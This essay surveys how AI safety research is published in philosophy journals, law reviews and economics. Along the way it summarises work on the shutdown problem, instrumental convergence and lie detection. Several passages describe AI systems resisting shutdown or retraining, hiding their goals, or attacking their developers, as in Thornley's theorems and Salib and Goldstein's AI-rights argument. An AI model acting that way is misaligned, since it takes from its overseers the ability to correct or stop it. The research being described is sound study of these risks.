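The second theorem suggests that exact indifference will be rare. If an agent is indifferent between a short run ending in shutdown and a longer one, a slight improvement to the longer run will make it prefer to stay on, and a slight improvement to the shorter run will make it prefer to shut down. An agent that makes fine enough distinctions to be useful will therefore often have a preference one way or the other. The third theorem concerns patience. An agent that cares enough about the future to be useful will give something up now to control the shutdown button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up.

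The forum draft of October 2023 was titled "The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems". In the journal, the subtitle became "an AI engineering puzzle for decision theorists", which makes the intended audience clearer. Thornley concedes near the start that shutdown is more an engineering problem than a philosophical one, but argues that philosophers should work on it anyway because they have practice in stating conditions on preferences and proving what follows. Thornley calls applying this skill to the design of artificial agents "constructive decision theory".

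Thornley has since updated the forum version, which now matches the journal article almost word for word. One forum reader complained that the paper tried to introduce newcomers to AI safety and prove theorems at the same time, and that the second theorem was already well known. Thornley replied that the intended readers were academic philosophers and decision theorists, who tend to be good at mathematics but new to AI safety. That audience would explain the new subtitle even if no referee asked for it.

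Thornley posted a preprint in March 2024 and revised it on 9 April, the day after the journal accepted the paper. In the preprint's abstract, the theorems "show" that agents meeting certain conditions will often interfere with the button, while in the journal's abstract they "suggest" it. A referee may have wanted the more cautious verb, or Thornley may have chosen it unprompted, since the forum version also has "suggest".

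The journal article also describes the problem without solving it. It corresponds to the first half of Thornley's earlier entry in a prize contest. Thornley recommends checking each of the theorems' conditions to find one that a useful and safe agent could violate, but says that a quick look turns up no clear candidate.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, argues for dropping the completeness condition. Completeness means roughly that when an agent has no preference between two options, any small improvement to one of them creates a preference. Thornley wants to train agents that have preferences between possible lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. ("POST" stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", and a trajectory is roughly the agent's life up to shutdown.) Such an agent might want as many paperclips as possible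 within a life of any given length, yet give up nothing to make its life longer.

Thornley finds the same pattern in choices of ice cream, though preferences like these may sound incoherent. A customer picks at random between pistachio and mint, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always picks mint with chips over plain mint. No numerical scores for the three flavours can reproduce these choices, since pistachio would have to score the same as both kinds of mint.

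Critics of incomplete preferences point out that a series of trades can leave such an agent paying for something it could have had for free. The agent might then complete its preferences to prevent this, and start to care about shutdown. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid these losses by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but for an engineer it only matters whether an agent can do it.

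To train such an agent, Thornley would reduce its reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length and hide its earlier choices of length from it. Its best policy is then to choose between lengths at random. Thornley and several co-authors tested this on simple agents in a separate 2025 machine-learning paper and found that it worked well. Thornley released the theoretical paper as a preprint. The philosophy journal had accepted the theorems without an experiment, but a training method needs one, and few members of a philosophy tenure committee could judge such an experiment.

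### Gallow and random desires

Gallow criticizes an argument from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom holds that a highly intelligent AI system could have almost any goal, but that it would be more likely to achieve most goals if it survived, kept those goals, became more intelligent, and acquired technology and resources. He uses this thesis, called instrumental convergence, to argue that the default result of creating a superintelligent machine is an existential catastrophe.

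In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the instrumental convergence thesis by giving an imaginary agent random desires. Each possible world gets a score for how much the agent wants it, drawn independently from a distribution that is symmetric around the same mean for every world. An action's expected utility is the average score of the worlds it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The difference between any two actions' expected utilities is then symmetrically distributed around zero, so the agent is as likely to prefer the first action as the second, even if the first is acquiring resources and the second is dancing the Macarena.

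With three or more options, some become more likely than others. Suppose the scores also follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The standard deviation of an action's expected utility is σ times the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes. An action with one certain outcome has a standard deviation of σ, and one with two equally likely outcomes has about 0.71σ. The more certain action is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. Random desires therefore favour actions that leave less to chance, but Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources or technology generally does so. Becoming more intelligent may leave more to chance, because the agent can't foresee what it will then choose.

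Gallow finds two further biases. In many simple cases the agent is more likely to keep its desires than to change them, as Bostrom said. It also tends to choose actions that give it more choices later. If it is offered five prizes on successive days, can take only one, and each is equally likely to be its favourite, it has an 80% chance of passing up the first. Gallow warns against treating this as an instinct for survival. An agent offered another choice each time it survives a round of Russian roulette may be more likely to play than to stop, because more of its possible plans begin with playing. Gallow concludes that these biases give Bostrom's prediction weak support at best.

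A reader of Gallow's forum draft objected that most agents with random desires would still acquire technology and resources early and use the additional power later. Gallow replied that two biases have opposite effects here, since plans that start by gaining power are more numerous but their results are harder to predict. Gallow did not know which bias was stronger. The reader then argued that the draft's central result was about the wrong question. Any two complete plans may be equally likely to suit a random set of desires, but most of the best plans could still begin with improving technology. To exclude both biases, the reader suggested considering a predictable world in which technology gives the agent no additional choices and only makes each of its actions more powerful.

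Much of this dispute depends on whether the scores an agent gives to different worlds are independent. If they are, a tiny change to the world is as likely as a huge one to produce something the agent loves, so the power to make huge changes has no special value. If similar worlds tend to have similar scores, an agent that can reach very different worlds has a better chance of finding one it likes much more, so power is useful for most desires. The second case seems closer to the kind of goal Bostrom had in mind.

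*Instrumental Divergence* doesn't address this objection. Gallow changed very little apart from the title. The abstract and conclusion are essentially the same, and the proofs, which forum readers had to open in a separate PDF, now follow the main text. Gallow also fixed typos and replaced "standard deviation" with "mean" where the wrong term had been used. A second forum reader had found the argument hard to follow and asked for a two- or three-page introduction setting out the main claims and assumptions, but the opening section stayed almost the same. Any serious objections the referees raised had little visible effect on the paper.

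The new title is bolder than the argument, since Gallow does find some convergence. The old title was a question, which may simply have suited a draft that invited comments better than a published article.

Philosophers have continued the debate in their own journals. In the same issue, Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and looks for one in the existing philosophical literature. Philosophical Studies later accepted Helena Ward and Jen Semler's *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* for another special issue. Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, their argument undermines the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow found most plausible.

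### Moral rules and the limits of the field

D'Alessandro also dropped a question mark from the title, which was "Is Deontological AI Safe?" in the draft. Deontology is the family of moral theories built on duties and prohibitions, such as a duty not to harm others. It seems a good basis for safe AI because it forbids many harms outright, whereas a system that only maximised good results might sacrifice people whenever doing so produced more good overall.

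D'Alessandro distinguishes moral alignment from safety, which people easily confuse. A system is morally aligned if plausible moral rules largely guide its behaviour and it can apply them to almost any action. It is safe if it does not unduly harm or endanger people. An abusive chatbot that can talk only to a few researchers who ignore its insults is safe but not morally aligned. Conversely, a morally aligned system might be unsafe because it follows a respectable moral theory to a catastrophic conclusion, and D'Alessandro argues that standard versions of deontology do not rule this out.

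When the two properties conflict and the possible harm is extreme, D'Alessandro would put safety first. People can usually reverse a safety measure, but not human extinction. They also can't be sure that they chose the right moral theory or that the system learned it correctly. D'Alessandro adds that there may be no objective moral truths, in which case moral rules would carry less weight against people's other reasons for wanting to survive. A final argument comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who thought humans would be right to resist wise and benevolent aliens who had concluded that the universe would be better without them.

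A philosophy journal has referees qualified to judge this sort of question, and the question did not go out of date during the year between draft and acceptance. Other papers in the issue address related questions. Gabriel's, for example, treats alignment as a matter of dealing fairly with people's competing claims.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems should count as AI safety research. Many researchers would agree if asked, but they often reserve the term for work on future catastrophes. On the broader definition, work on biased algorithms and invasions of privacy also belongs to the field, and the people who do it should have a voice when governments discuss AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundaries have more influence once journals, funders and departments adopt them. The special issue itself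 had a small influence of this kind by including Rachel Etta Rudolph's paper on bias in machine learning.

### Results that go out of date

Slow publication does more damage to findings about particular AI systems than to conceptual arguments. "Still no lie detector for language models: probing empirical and conceptual roadblocks", by Levinstein and Herrmann, contains both. A lie detector would reveal when a model's output conflicts with what the model internally represents as true. The claim that there is still no such detector could become outdated a month after publication if someone built one, and developers replace their models much faster than a journal assembles a special issue. The conceptual roadblocks should last longer, because a detector that works on one model does not settle what it means for a model to believe something.

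Thornley's theorems cannot go out of date in this way, because their conclusions hold for any agent that meets the conditions, no matter who built it or when. New systems can only change how much the theorems matter. In the journal article, Thornley still had to argue that powerful agents might not be far off. By 2025, Thornley could begin with agents that click, type and search on a user's computer, and cite research on systems that hide what they are doing.

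The same preprint shows that a lie detector was still needed. One of Thornley's reasons for wanting an additional defence is that developers can't check whether an agent has learned the right lesson from its training. An early negative result about lie detection therefore remained relevant two years later, but a reader in 2025 would have needed newer experiments to know whether it still held.

These differences give philosophers who need journal articles a reason to prefer theorems and conceptual arguments to experiments. After half a year in review, an experiment may need repeating on newer models, while a theorem is almost unaffected. We can't tell from the issue how strong this incentive is, since philosophers mostly write conceptual papers anyway.

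### Paying for the next one

The fellowship paid its members for time to write, and the editors of the special issue took the subject seriously. If all eleven fellows received the full $60,000, their grants totaled $660,000, more than most philosophy departments could spend on one subject. That comes to about $37,000 for each of the eighteen papers, not counting fees, housing and speakers.

Under this arrangement, the editors also had close ties to the authors. Kirk-Giannini had been a fellow alongside eight of the first authors, and Hendrycks ran the organisation that had paid them. On a CV, the articles look like any others in Philosophical Studies, but a sceptical tenure committee that knew of these ties might discount them. It might equally conclude that few other philosophers knew the subject well enough to judge the articles.

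A doctoral student who could not easily take seven months off asked under *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* whether the fellowship would run again, and the organisers made no promise. The Center's page describes only the 2023 programme, so a philosopher who could not attend that year may not have had another chance.

The journal has remained open to the subject. Gordon (2025), in *Special Issue Superintelligent Robots*, extended the deadline for another issue of Philosophical Studies to 31 October 2025. That issue accepted the paper on goal preservation, which came out of a project run through two outside organisations, the Future Impact Group and the Global Priorities Institute. A call for a third issue, Philosophical Studies' *Generative AI Companions* (2026), closed on 1 June 2026 and concerned what chatbot companions are and whether relationships with them are morally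 troubling.

Special issues on AI are no longer unusual at this journal, but each has its own topic and deadline. Thornley's theorems would not have fit an issue on chatbot companions. A philosopher who finished a paper on shutdown in December 2023 had missed the call for the AI safety issue and would normally have had to submit it as a regular paper. A permanent journal such as Philosophy of AI can take papers at any time.

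## American law reviews

An American law professor can send the same manuscript to fifty law reviews at once and often has an offer within a month, whereas a philosopher has to submit to one journal at a time and wait for its answer. Law students make most of the law reviews' publication decisions, which count toward the author's next job or tenure.

### Hiring and tenure

Few people go straight from law school into law teaching. *So You Want to Be an Environmental Law Professor*, a study of people hired between 2011 and 2022 to teach environmental law, found that 81% had first held a fellowship or visiting post and 79% had another degree besides their first law degree. They were hired an average of nine years after finishing law school, though the most common gap was five years. A fellowship gives future candidates time to write the articles hiring committees want to see.

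American law schools hire few new tenure-track professors each year. Sarah Lawsky, a law professor who collects hiring reports every year, had counted 105 new tenure-track hires at 75 schools by the end of May, according to TaxProf Blog's *Prof. Lawsky's Entry-Level Hiring Report (2025-2026)* (2026). The University of Illinois College of Law's *Lawsky updates Entry-Level Law School Hiring Report* gives 108. Both counts are below the 2022 to 2025 average of 122 a year but above the 2014 to 2021 average of 76. Professors seeking to move between law schools did worse. By late April, Brian Leiter had heard of about thirty such moves, compared with more than 100 the year before, and he blamed uncertainty about federal funding (quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Decrease in Lateral Hiring at Law Schools* (2026)). Later reports brought the total up to about half the previous year's.

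Where candidates studied matters a great deal. According to Leiter Reports' *Lawsky's Entry-Level Hiring Report for 25-26* (2026), as many as half of the new hires in many years come from Harvard, Yale, Stanford, Chicago, New York University and Columbia. Success rates vary widely even among these six. More than 80% of Chicago's candidates found a post in 2026, while a quarter or less of New York University's do in most years.

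Publication in a prominent law review can help a candidate with a less famous degree. Nearly every law school has a general law review, its "flagship", and authors rank the flagships largely by the school's rank. A tax law professor who cannot judge an article about AI can still recognise the Virginia Law Review. But *The Coming Law Review Shortage*, an essay by Fagan, a law professor in Houston, notes that student editors use an author's affiliation and earlier publications as a shortcut when judging articles. Candidates without strong credentials are therefore less likely to get a prestigious placement, even though they need one most.

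Placement matters less for tenure than on the job market, because the tenure committee also has letters from outside scholars who have read the work. An article in a lower-ranked review can still count toward a requirement like UNC's three articles. A better placement mainly helps professors who want to move to another school.

These expectations can delay safety research before an author has written anything. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, described his own case in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. When he went on the job market, he said, nobody could apply as a scholar of law and AI. A candidate had to be, for example, a scholar of civil procedure who happened to have a paper on machine learning and class actions. Salib thought of an article on rights for AI systems around then, but mostly left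 the idea alone because other legal academics thought the subject was too much like science fiction. He decided to work fully on law and advanced AI once he had mostly finished "an otherwise pretty normal-looking tenure package". Faster journal review would not have shortened this delay, because no journal had yet seen the article.

### From submission to offer

Suppose an assistant professor has written an article on who should pay when an AI agent causes damage. She posts it on SSRN and waits for one of the two main submission seasons, which begin around 1 February and 1 August. On the opening day she submits it to fifty law reviews through Scholastica, a website that 747 law reviews use to receive and judge articles. Scholastica's *Law Review Submission Insights* (2026) reports that just over half of the submissions in 2025 arrived in the six weeks after those two dates.

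At each law review, some of the student editors read the manuscripts, or at least their abstracts and introductions, and pass the promising ones to a larger group for a vote. Salib believes that at the Harvard Law Review this group is the whole membership, perhaps sixty students. Under Stanford Law Review's *Article Submissions* policy, the editors who vote don't know who wrote the article, although an editor could presumably find out by searching for the title on SSRN.

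After three weeks, a review at a school ranked about ninetieth offers to publish the article and gives the professor a week to reply. She would prefer a better-known review, so she sends an "expedite" request to every review on her list that she ranks higher, telling them that she has an offer and when it expires. If a review at a school ranked fortieth then makes an offer, she can use it to send another round of requests to the reviews above that one. When she accepts an offer, she withdraws the article everywhere else.

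According to Scholastica, some editors read an article quickly after an expedite request and others ignore the request. Stanford and several other leading reviews agreed in 2011 to give authors at least seven days to consider any offer. On its *For Authors* page, the NYU Law Review gives authors only one hour to accept an offer that follows an expedite request, and states that a request brings no competitive advantage. Still, being read sooner may help an author at reviews that fill their places as they go, such as the California Law Review.

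Law reviews decide quickly. In 2025, acceptances on Scholastica took an average of 19 days and rejections 47. About 80% of offers came within 25 days of submission and over 90% within 40, though a few took as long as 150. Lower-ranked reviews bear some of the burden of this speed, because their editors select articles and authors then use those offers to get others elsewhere.

Scholastica recorded one acceptance for every 14 rejections in 2025, or about 7% of decisions, slightly lower than the year before. Most law reviews on Scholastica specialise in one area of law, and the best-known general reviews are much harder to get into. Fagan cites an April 2025 statement by the George Washington Law Review that it had received more than 2,500 submissions for eight places. That is 0.3%, though the share of submissions receiving offers would be higher if some authors declined.

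These rates make publication look harder than it is, because each review that receives an article counts it separately. Fagan estimates that about 5,000 articles a year compete for 5,600 places. If authors sent each article to fifty reviews, the reviews would receive 250,000 submissions and could publish only 2.2% of them, even though there would be a place for every article.

### The value of fifty submissions

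If each of *n* reviews accepts an article with probability *p*, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them reject it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one offer is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With fifty reviews and a 3% chance of acceptance at each, the chance of at least one offer is 78%. A philosopher making fifty submissions one after another would need more than four and a half years, at the 1.1 months per decision calculated earlier for the Journal of Philosophy.

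| Chance of acceptance at each review | Average number of offers from 50 reviews | Chance of at least one offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.15 | 14% |
| 3% | 1.5 | 78% |
| 7% | 3.5 | 97% |

Assuming independence makes these chances too high. All fifty reviews receive the same article, and their editors are students of similar age and training who tend to like the same topics. If one review rejects an article because its subject seems strange, others probably will too.

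Suppose a fifth of articles appeal to student editors and have an 11% chance of an offer from each review, while the rest have a 1% chance. The average chance is still 3%. Across fifty reviews, an article in the first group has a 99.7% chance of at least one offer, and an article in the second group has a 39% chance. The overall chance of at least one offer is then 52%, compared with 78% if every article had a 3% chance at each review. Articles still get 1.5 offers on average, but the popular ones get most of them.

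Expedite requests make offers cluster even more, since one offer can lead to others, but they don't help an author who has none. An author whose article gets no offers in February can revise it and resubmit it in August to most of the same reviews, some of which will have new editors the following February.

### Articles written with AI

Placing an article could soon get harder. Fagan expects language models to raise the number of articles from about 5,000 a year to 8,000, mainly because professors who already publish regularly will write faster. The most productive quarter would go from two articles a year to three, and the middle half from one every two years to one a year. With 5,600 places available, about 2,400 articles would be left without a place. (Fagan gives the shortage as 3,000, but that is the increase in articles.) Fagan estimates that the flagships of the top fifty schools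 have 856 places, enough for 17% of articles now and 11% after the increase. Fagan calls these estimates rough and discloses using ChatGPT to edit the essay.

Julian Nyarko ran published articles from top law reviews through the AI detector Pangram, and Leiter Reports' *How often is AI being used to write (some or all of)* (2026) gives his results. There is no comparably good count of AI-written submissions.

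| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles tested | 273 | 165 |
| With any sign of AI-written text | 9 (3.3%) | 25 (15.2%) |
| With more than 5% AI-written words | 5 (1.8%) | 9 (5.5%) |
| Share of all words | 0.20% | 1.10% |

The detector estimated that AI wrote almost two-thirds of one 2026 article. In four others, it found signs of AI writing only in the abstract. Detector errors alone are unlikely to explain the rise. Even if all nine articles flagged from 2025 were false alarms, the same error rate would account for only five or six of the 25 flagged from 2026. Many of the 2026 articles were probably submitted the year before, so the share among current submissions may be higher.

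A false alarm from an AI detector could be serious for an individual author. In 2026 a professor posted that someone at a well-ranked law school had submitted an article that Pangram rated 79% AI-generated. Above the Law's *Dear Law Review editors* warned against judging such cases quickly and argued that detectors can wrongly flag autistic writers. The NYU Law Review asks all authors to fill in a form about AI use, even if they used none.

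### Three safety articles

The time from preprint to print differs greatly among three well-known articles on AI safety. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving some AI systems legal rights. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls for AI agents that refuse to break the law. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil) proposes making AI companies pay more of the cost of the risks they create.

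| Subject | Public preprint | Accepted | Print | Preprint to print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI rights | by 3 August 2024 | by 28 June 2025 | June 2026 | about 22 months |
| Law-following AI | 2 May 2025 | by 13 May 2025 | September 2025 | about 4 months |
| Liability for AI risk | by 13 February 2024 | by June 2026 | due in 2027 | at least 34 months |

Salib wrote the first article with Simon Goldstein, a philosopher who also co-wrote the paper on shutdown-seeking AI in the Philosophical Studies issue. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Under current law, such a system would be a company's property. If its goals differed from the company's, the company would want to shut it down or reprogram it, and the system would have reason to resist.

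Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, even though both would prefer peace. Suppose, for illustration, that peace is worth 3 to each side, mutual attack 1, attacking a peaceful opponent 4, and being attacked while peaceful 0. Attacking is then worth more whatever the other side does. If the two sides can make enforceable contracts, and years of trade add 5 to the value of peace, then peace is worth 8 and neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. A side that expects an attack should still attack first, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

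For this reason Salib and Goldstein would let AGIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They reject two simpler remedies. Threatening an AGI with punishment achieves little if it already expects to be shut down, and a right not to be shut down benefits the AGI at people's expense, so people could not credibly promise to respect it. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, objected that trade fails if people can't tell whether an AGI has done what they paid for, such as making a vaccine with no fatal effects years later. Salib answered that contract law already deals with hidden defects. For instance, the time limit for a lawsuit can start when the buyer could have discovered the harm, though this helps only if the buyer can still sue.

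The preprint was already public when Barnett (2024) linked to it in a forum post, *AI Rights for Human Safety*. The authors kept updating it almost until it went to print. The printed version mentions Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, and includes notes that they checked that April. The long wait also let them cite experiments from after the first draft in which AI models hid their goals or resisted attempts to change them, which strengthened the evidence for one of the article's main premises. AI systems were still property, so the legal starting point did not change.

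Some claims also became stronger. In the draft abstract, Salib and Goldstein wrote that leading researchers agree that "some" of these systems will probably have goals people do not want. In the published abstract, they wrote that such systems will have unwanted goals "by default". Between the draft and the journal version, they also went from calling existing legal institutions unprepared to warning that existing law will make the danger worse. They may have changed their minds as the evidence grew, or they may have wanted a clearer case for a legal audience.

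*Law-Following AI* reached print fastest. Cullen O'Keefe had introduced the idea in forum posts compiled in August 2022. The article develops it and proposes treating AI agents as "legal actors", which have duties but need not have rights. An agent working for a government, for example, should refuse an order to hack a political rival's bus and drive it off a bridge. Suing officials afterwards is a weak safeguard because the law often protects them from liability, so O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build obedience to the law into the agent.

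This proposal doesn't contradict Salib and Goldstein's claim that duties alone won't deter an AGI, because the two articles rely on different mechanisms. An agent that developers have successfully designed to obey the law will do so without needing to fear punishment, while deterrence is meant for an agent whose design has failed. *Law-Following AI* therefore depends on the technical premise that developers can train agents to obey the law reliably and can check that they have done so.

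The SSRN version of *Law-Following AI* is dated 2 May 2025. When O'Keefe announced the paper on 13 May, it was already due to appear in the Fordham Law Review that autumn. Other researchers discussed it at a workshop in August, reported in O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Some of the law still changed within four months. The printed article describes the second draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as the current one, but the final code came out in July. It lists New York's RAISE Act, a bill on the safety of advanced AI, as introduced in March, although the state legislature passed it in June. These details matter to readers who want to know the current rules, but they do little to weaken the main argument, which relies on AI systems becoming better at reading and applying law.

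Gabriel Weil of Touro University has waited the longest. His article concerns tort law, the rules under which people can sue for harm. Weil (2024) explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that a victim usually has to prove that a company was negligent, and that courts can award only limited punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's loss). Weil would make companies liable for some AI harms even without proof of negligence. He would also let courts award larger punitive damages when an accident could easily have become a catastrophe.

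The second proposal addresses disasters after which nobody could collect damages, because the courts would be destroyed or every company involved would be bankrupt. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of such harm, and a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller accident that reveals the same danger. The expected catastrophic harm is $1 billion. To make the company bear that cost in advance, a court would have to add $100 billion to the damages for the smaller accident. Few companies could pay this, which is one reason to require insurance as well, as Weil proposes. The scheme also works only if smaller accidents come first, and AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) discusses how common such warnings would be.

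Weil's summary of the draft went online on 13 February 2024. More than two years later, Salib and Goldstein's notes listed the article under a new title, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, as forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review in 2027. Fast decisions on Scholastica therefore do not guarantee early publication. The dates do not show whether other reviews rejected the article, or whether Weil held it back to revise it or to seek a better offer.

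In the meantime, Rhode Island legislators considered a bill in 2025 to make AI developers liable for some harms without proof of negligence, and federal proposals that year would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Weil could respond without waiting for the law review. He argued against the federal moratorium in a short online article, *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), and presented his framework in a Harvard talk, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. This gave readers his argument early, but he still needed an acceptance from the law review, though not the printed issue, to get career credit.

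### What student editors look for

The median article submitted through Scholastica in 2025 was 21,656 words long, and the longest was 216,621. California Law Review's *For Authors* page sets a limit of 35,000 words, including footnotes. *Law-Following AI* is 73 pages long and *AI Rights for Human Safety* about 90, while a machine-learning conference paper is often eight or nine pages.

Much of the additional length is background. Salib and Goldstein state their proposal in the introduction, but the section defending contract and property rights doesn't start until the article's 47th page. *Law-Following AI* has more than 160 footnotes in its first 28 pages, on subjects including Isaac Asimov's robots and the trial of animals. A general editor needs some of this explanation to follow the argument, though a specialist reviewer would probably ask the author to cut it.

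Salib's defence is that people use law review articles as reference works. He says almost nobody, including other law professors, reads a whole article. Readers start with the introduction, think of an objection and turn to the part that should answer it. Judges and officials use articles similarly, and occasionally an article's ideas become policy. Salib's example is Lina Khan, whose student article on antitrust law helped her become head of the Federal Trade Commission.

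Authors also have a strong reason to tell editors that their work is new. Salib and Goldstein describe their article as the first systematic study of how law affects the risk of conflict between people and AI, and say their formal model is, to their knowledge, the first of its kind. They may well be right, but student editors who don't know the literature can hardly check. *Law-Following AI* is more modest, and cites both similar proposals and the forum posts it developed from.

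Student editors check citations in great detail. They can confirm that a survey of AI researchers gives the figure an author quotes, but may not know whether the survey is any good. Similarly, they can follow the table of payoffs in a game-theory model without being able to judge whether the payoffs are realistic. When Salib presented the article at Fordham's law school in autumn 2024, the faculty immediately began to argue about whether its payoffs were realistic. Salib and Goldstein also presented it to philosophers and AI safety researchers. O'Keefe and his co-authors thank several AI researchers for comments. Safety articles in law reviews can therefore get expert criticism, but the authors choose whom to ask and may ignore the answers.

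Salib accepts that student editors know less than academics about what is original or persuasive, but still slightly prefers them. Goldstein has told him that philosophers write for the few specialists likely to review them, which rewards narrow topics and makes unfashionable ideas hard to publish. A law review has dozens of clever readers with fewer fixed opinions, and one who knows game theory can explain it to the others. Salib had expected *AI Rights for Human Safety* to get no offer or one from a random law review. Virginia accepted it, which suggests that students were more willing to consider the subject than many professors had been a few years earlier. But this is only one case, and critics of student editing complain that editors favour fashionable topics, which by 2025 included AI.

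Law journals in Europe mostly use academic referees. The Modern Law Review in Britain does, and it expects authors not to submit an article elsewhere at the same time. Some Australian journals, such as the Melbourne University Law Review, have student editors and academic referees. An author at a refereed journal gets criticism from someone who knows the legal literature, but a rejection can delay publication by months. Referees from law would be well placed to test Weil's account of punitive damages, but editors would also need a referee from machine learning to judge whether developers can train an AI agent to obey the law.

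## Economics and political science

Economists, like philosophers, have to submit a paper to one journal at a time, whereas American law professors can submit to fifty at once. This delays publication, so economists release working papers first. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, issues its members' manuscripts before any journal has reviewed them, and other economists read and cite them straight away. Authors still need journal publications for tenure, and at leading departments five journals matter far more than all the others.

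### The top five

The "top five" journals in economics are Econometrica, the Quarterly Journal of Economics, the American Economic Review, the Review of Economic Studies and the Journal of Political Economy. Heckman and Moktan (2018), in *Publishing and promotion in economics*, estimated how much publishing in these journals matters for tenure. They collected the job and publication histories of tenure-track economists hired by the top 35 American departments between 1996 and 2010, and compared how quickly people with different publication records got tenure in their first post.

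Candidates with three top-five articles got tenure at a rate 370% higher than candidates with similar numbers of articles in other journals. A rate 4.7 times as high does not mean that 4.7 times as many candidates eventually got tenure. For example, if the second group's rate were a constant 5% a year, about 30% of them would have tenure after seven years, compared with 81% at 4.7 times that rate.

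Papers in the top five economics journals may also be better, so the journal's name may explain only part of their advantage in tenure decisions. To separate the two effects, Heckman and Moktan surveyed assistant and associate professors at the top 50 departments about two identical candidates with the same number of articles of the same quality, one published in the top five and the other elsewhere. If only quality mattered, the candidates would have equal chances. Respondents at the ten highest-ranked departments gave the top-five candidate an 89% chance of being the one to get tenure, and those at lower-ranked departments put it slightly higher. Junior professors may misjudge their tenure committees, but their beliefs still affect what they write and where they submit it.

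A committee that relies on the top five economics journals will overlook many influential papers. The median article in the Review of Economics and Statistics, which is outside the top five, has more citations than 38% of top-five articles after adjusting for age. Three journals outside the top five published 13.6% of the most-cited 1% of articles in Heckman and Moktan's data. Heckman and Moktan want departments to read candidates' work, including unpublished working papers, instead of counting journal placements. Their study appeared in the Journal of Economic Literature in 2020, two years after they released it as a working paper.

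Few papers get into the top five journals. According to the World Bank's *The State of Development Journals 2026*, the American Economic Review received 2,114 submissions in 2025, desk-rejected 34% of them and published 115 papers (5.4%). The journal's editor thought it could accept 8 to 10% without losing its standing. If all five journals accepted 5.4% of papers and decided independently, a paper sent to each in turn would have a 24% chance of getting into one. An economist would then have to write about twelve papers to expect three top-five articles. Members of leading departments presumably do better than the average author, but they still can't count on publishing in the top five.

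The World Bank's survey, which the economist David McKenzie compiles every year, mainly covers twelve development economics journals. They received 16,767 submissions in 2025, 34% more than the year before, and published 1,147 papers, 22% more. Editors desk-rejected an average of 74% of submissions and accepted about 40% of the papers they sent to referees, which implies an overall acceptance rate of around 10%. Dividing publications by submissions gives 6.8%, partly because many of the papers published in 2025 were submitted earlier, when the journals received fewer papers. Papers that went to referees waited an average of two to five months for a first decision, depending on the journal. Revisions and rejections by other journals add to that time, which is how Florida's economists arrive at more than two years for the leading journals.

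### Hard papers and important ones

George Akerlof, who won a Nobel prize in economics, thinks the field's leading journals select for the wrong qualities. In *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (2020), he argues that economists reward "hard" research, which relies on numbers and equations, over "soft" research, and so neglect important questions that are difficult to treat in a hard way. He wants more tolerance in deciding what to publish and whom to promote. A journal had accepted the article by July 2019, eleven months before it appeared in print (AEA, *Financial Times features forthcoming JEL paper*, 2019).

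The argument builds on Glenn Ellison's *Evolving Standards for Academic Publishing*, which models each paper as having two qualities: the importance of its main ideas and everything else, such as how thoroughly the author has developed them. In one version of the model, referees overrate their own papers and learn from experience how much weight to give each quality. Over many years, the norm shifts so that journals demand more revisions and articles grow longer.

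Eric Rasmusen, another economist, replied to Akerlof in a 2020 blog post, *Hardness versus Importance in Economics*. Rasmusen divides hardness into precision, which is good, and difficulty, which is not. He suspects that editors like difficult papers because professors spend much of their time judging people. A difficult paper suggests that the author is clever and works hard, while a two-page proof of something important may look too easy for a leading journal. Difficulty also protects the editor, because colleagues will laugh at an editor who publishes a simple paper that turns out to be wrong, but few will read far enough into a difficult paper to notice a mistake. Rasmusen admits that this is speculation about editors' psychology and suggests interviewing them to test it.

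Research on catastrophic risks from AI may well be neglected in this way, since nobody has data on human extinction. Economists can still make the subject hard in Akerlof's sense by building a mathematical model, but they have to guess some of the numbers in it.

### Jones on growth and extinction

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, built such a model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023). A planner decides how many years, *T*, to use advanced AI. Each year of use makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g* and carries a risk *δ* of human extinction. After *T* years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(*gT*), and the probability that anyone is alive is e^(−*δT*). The planner wants to maximise that probability multiplied by the utility people get from their consumption.

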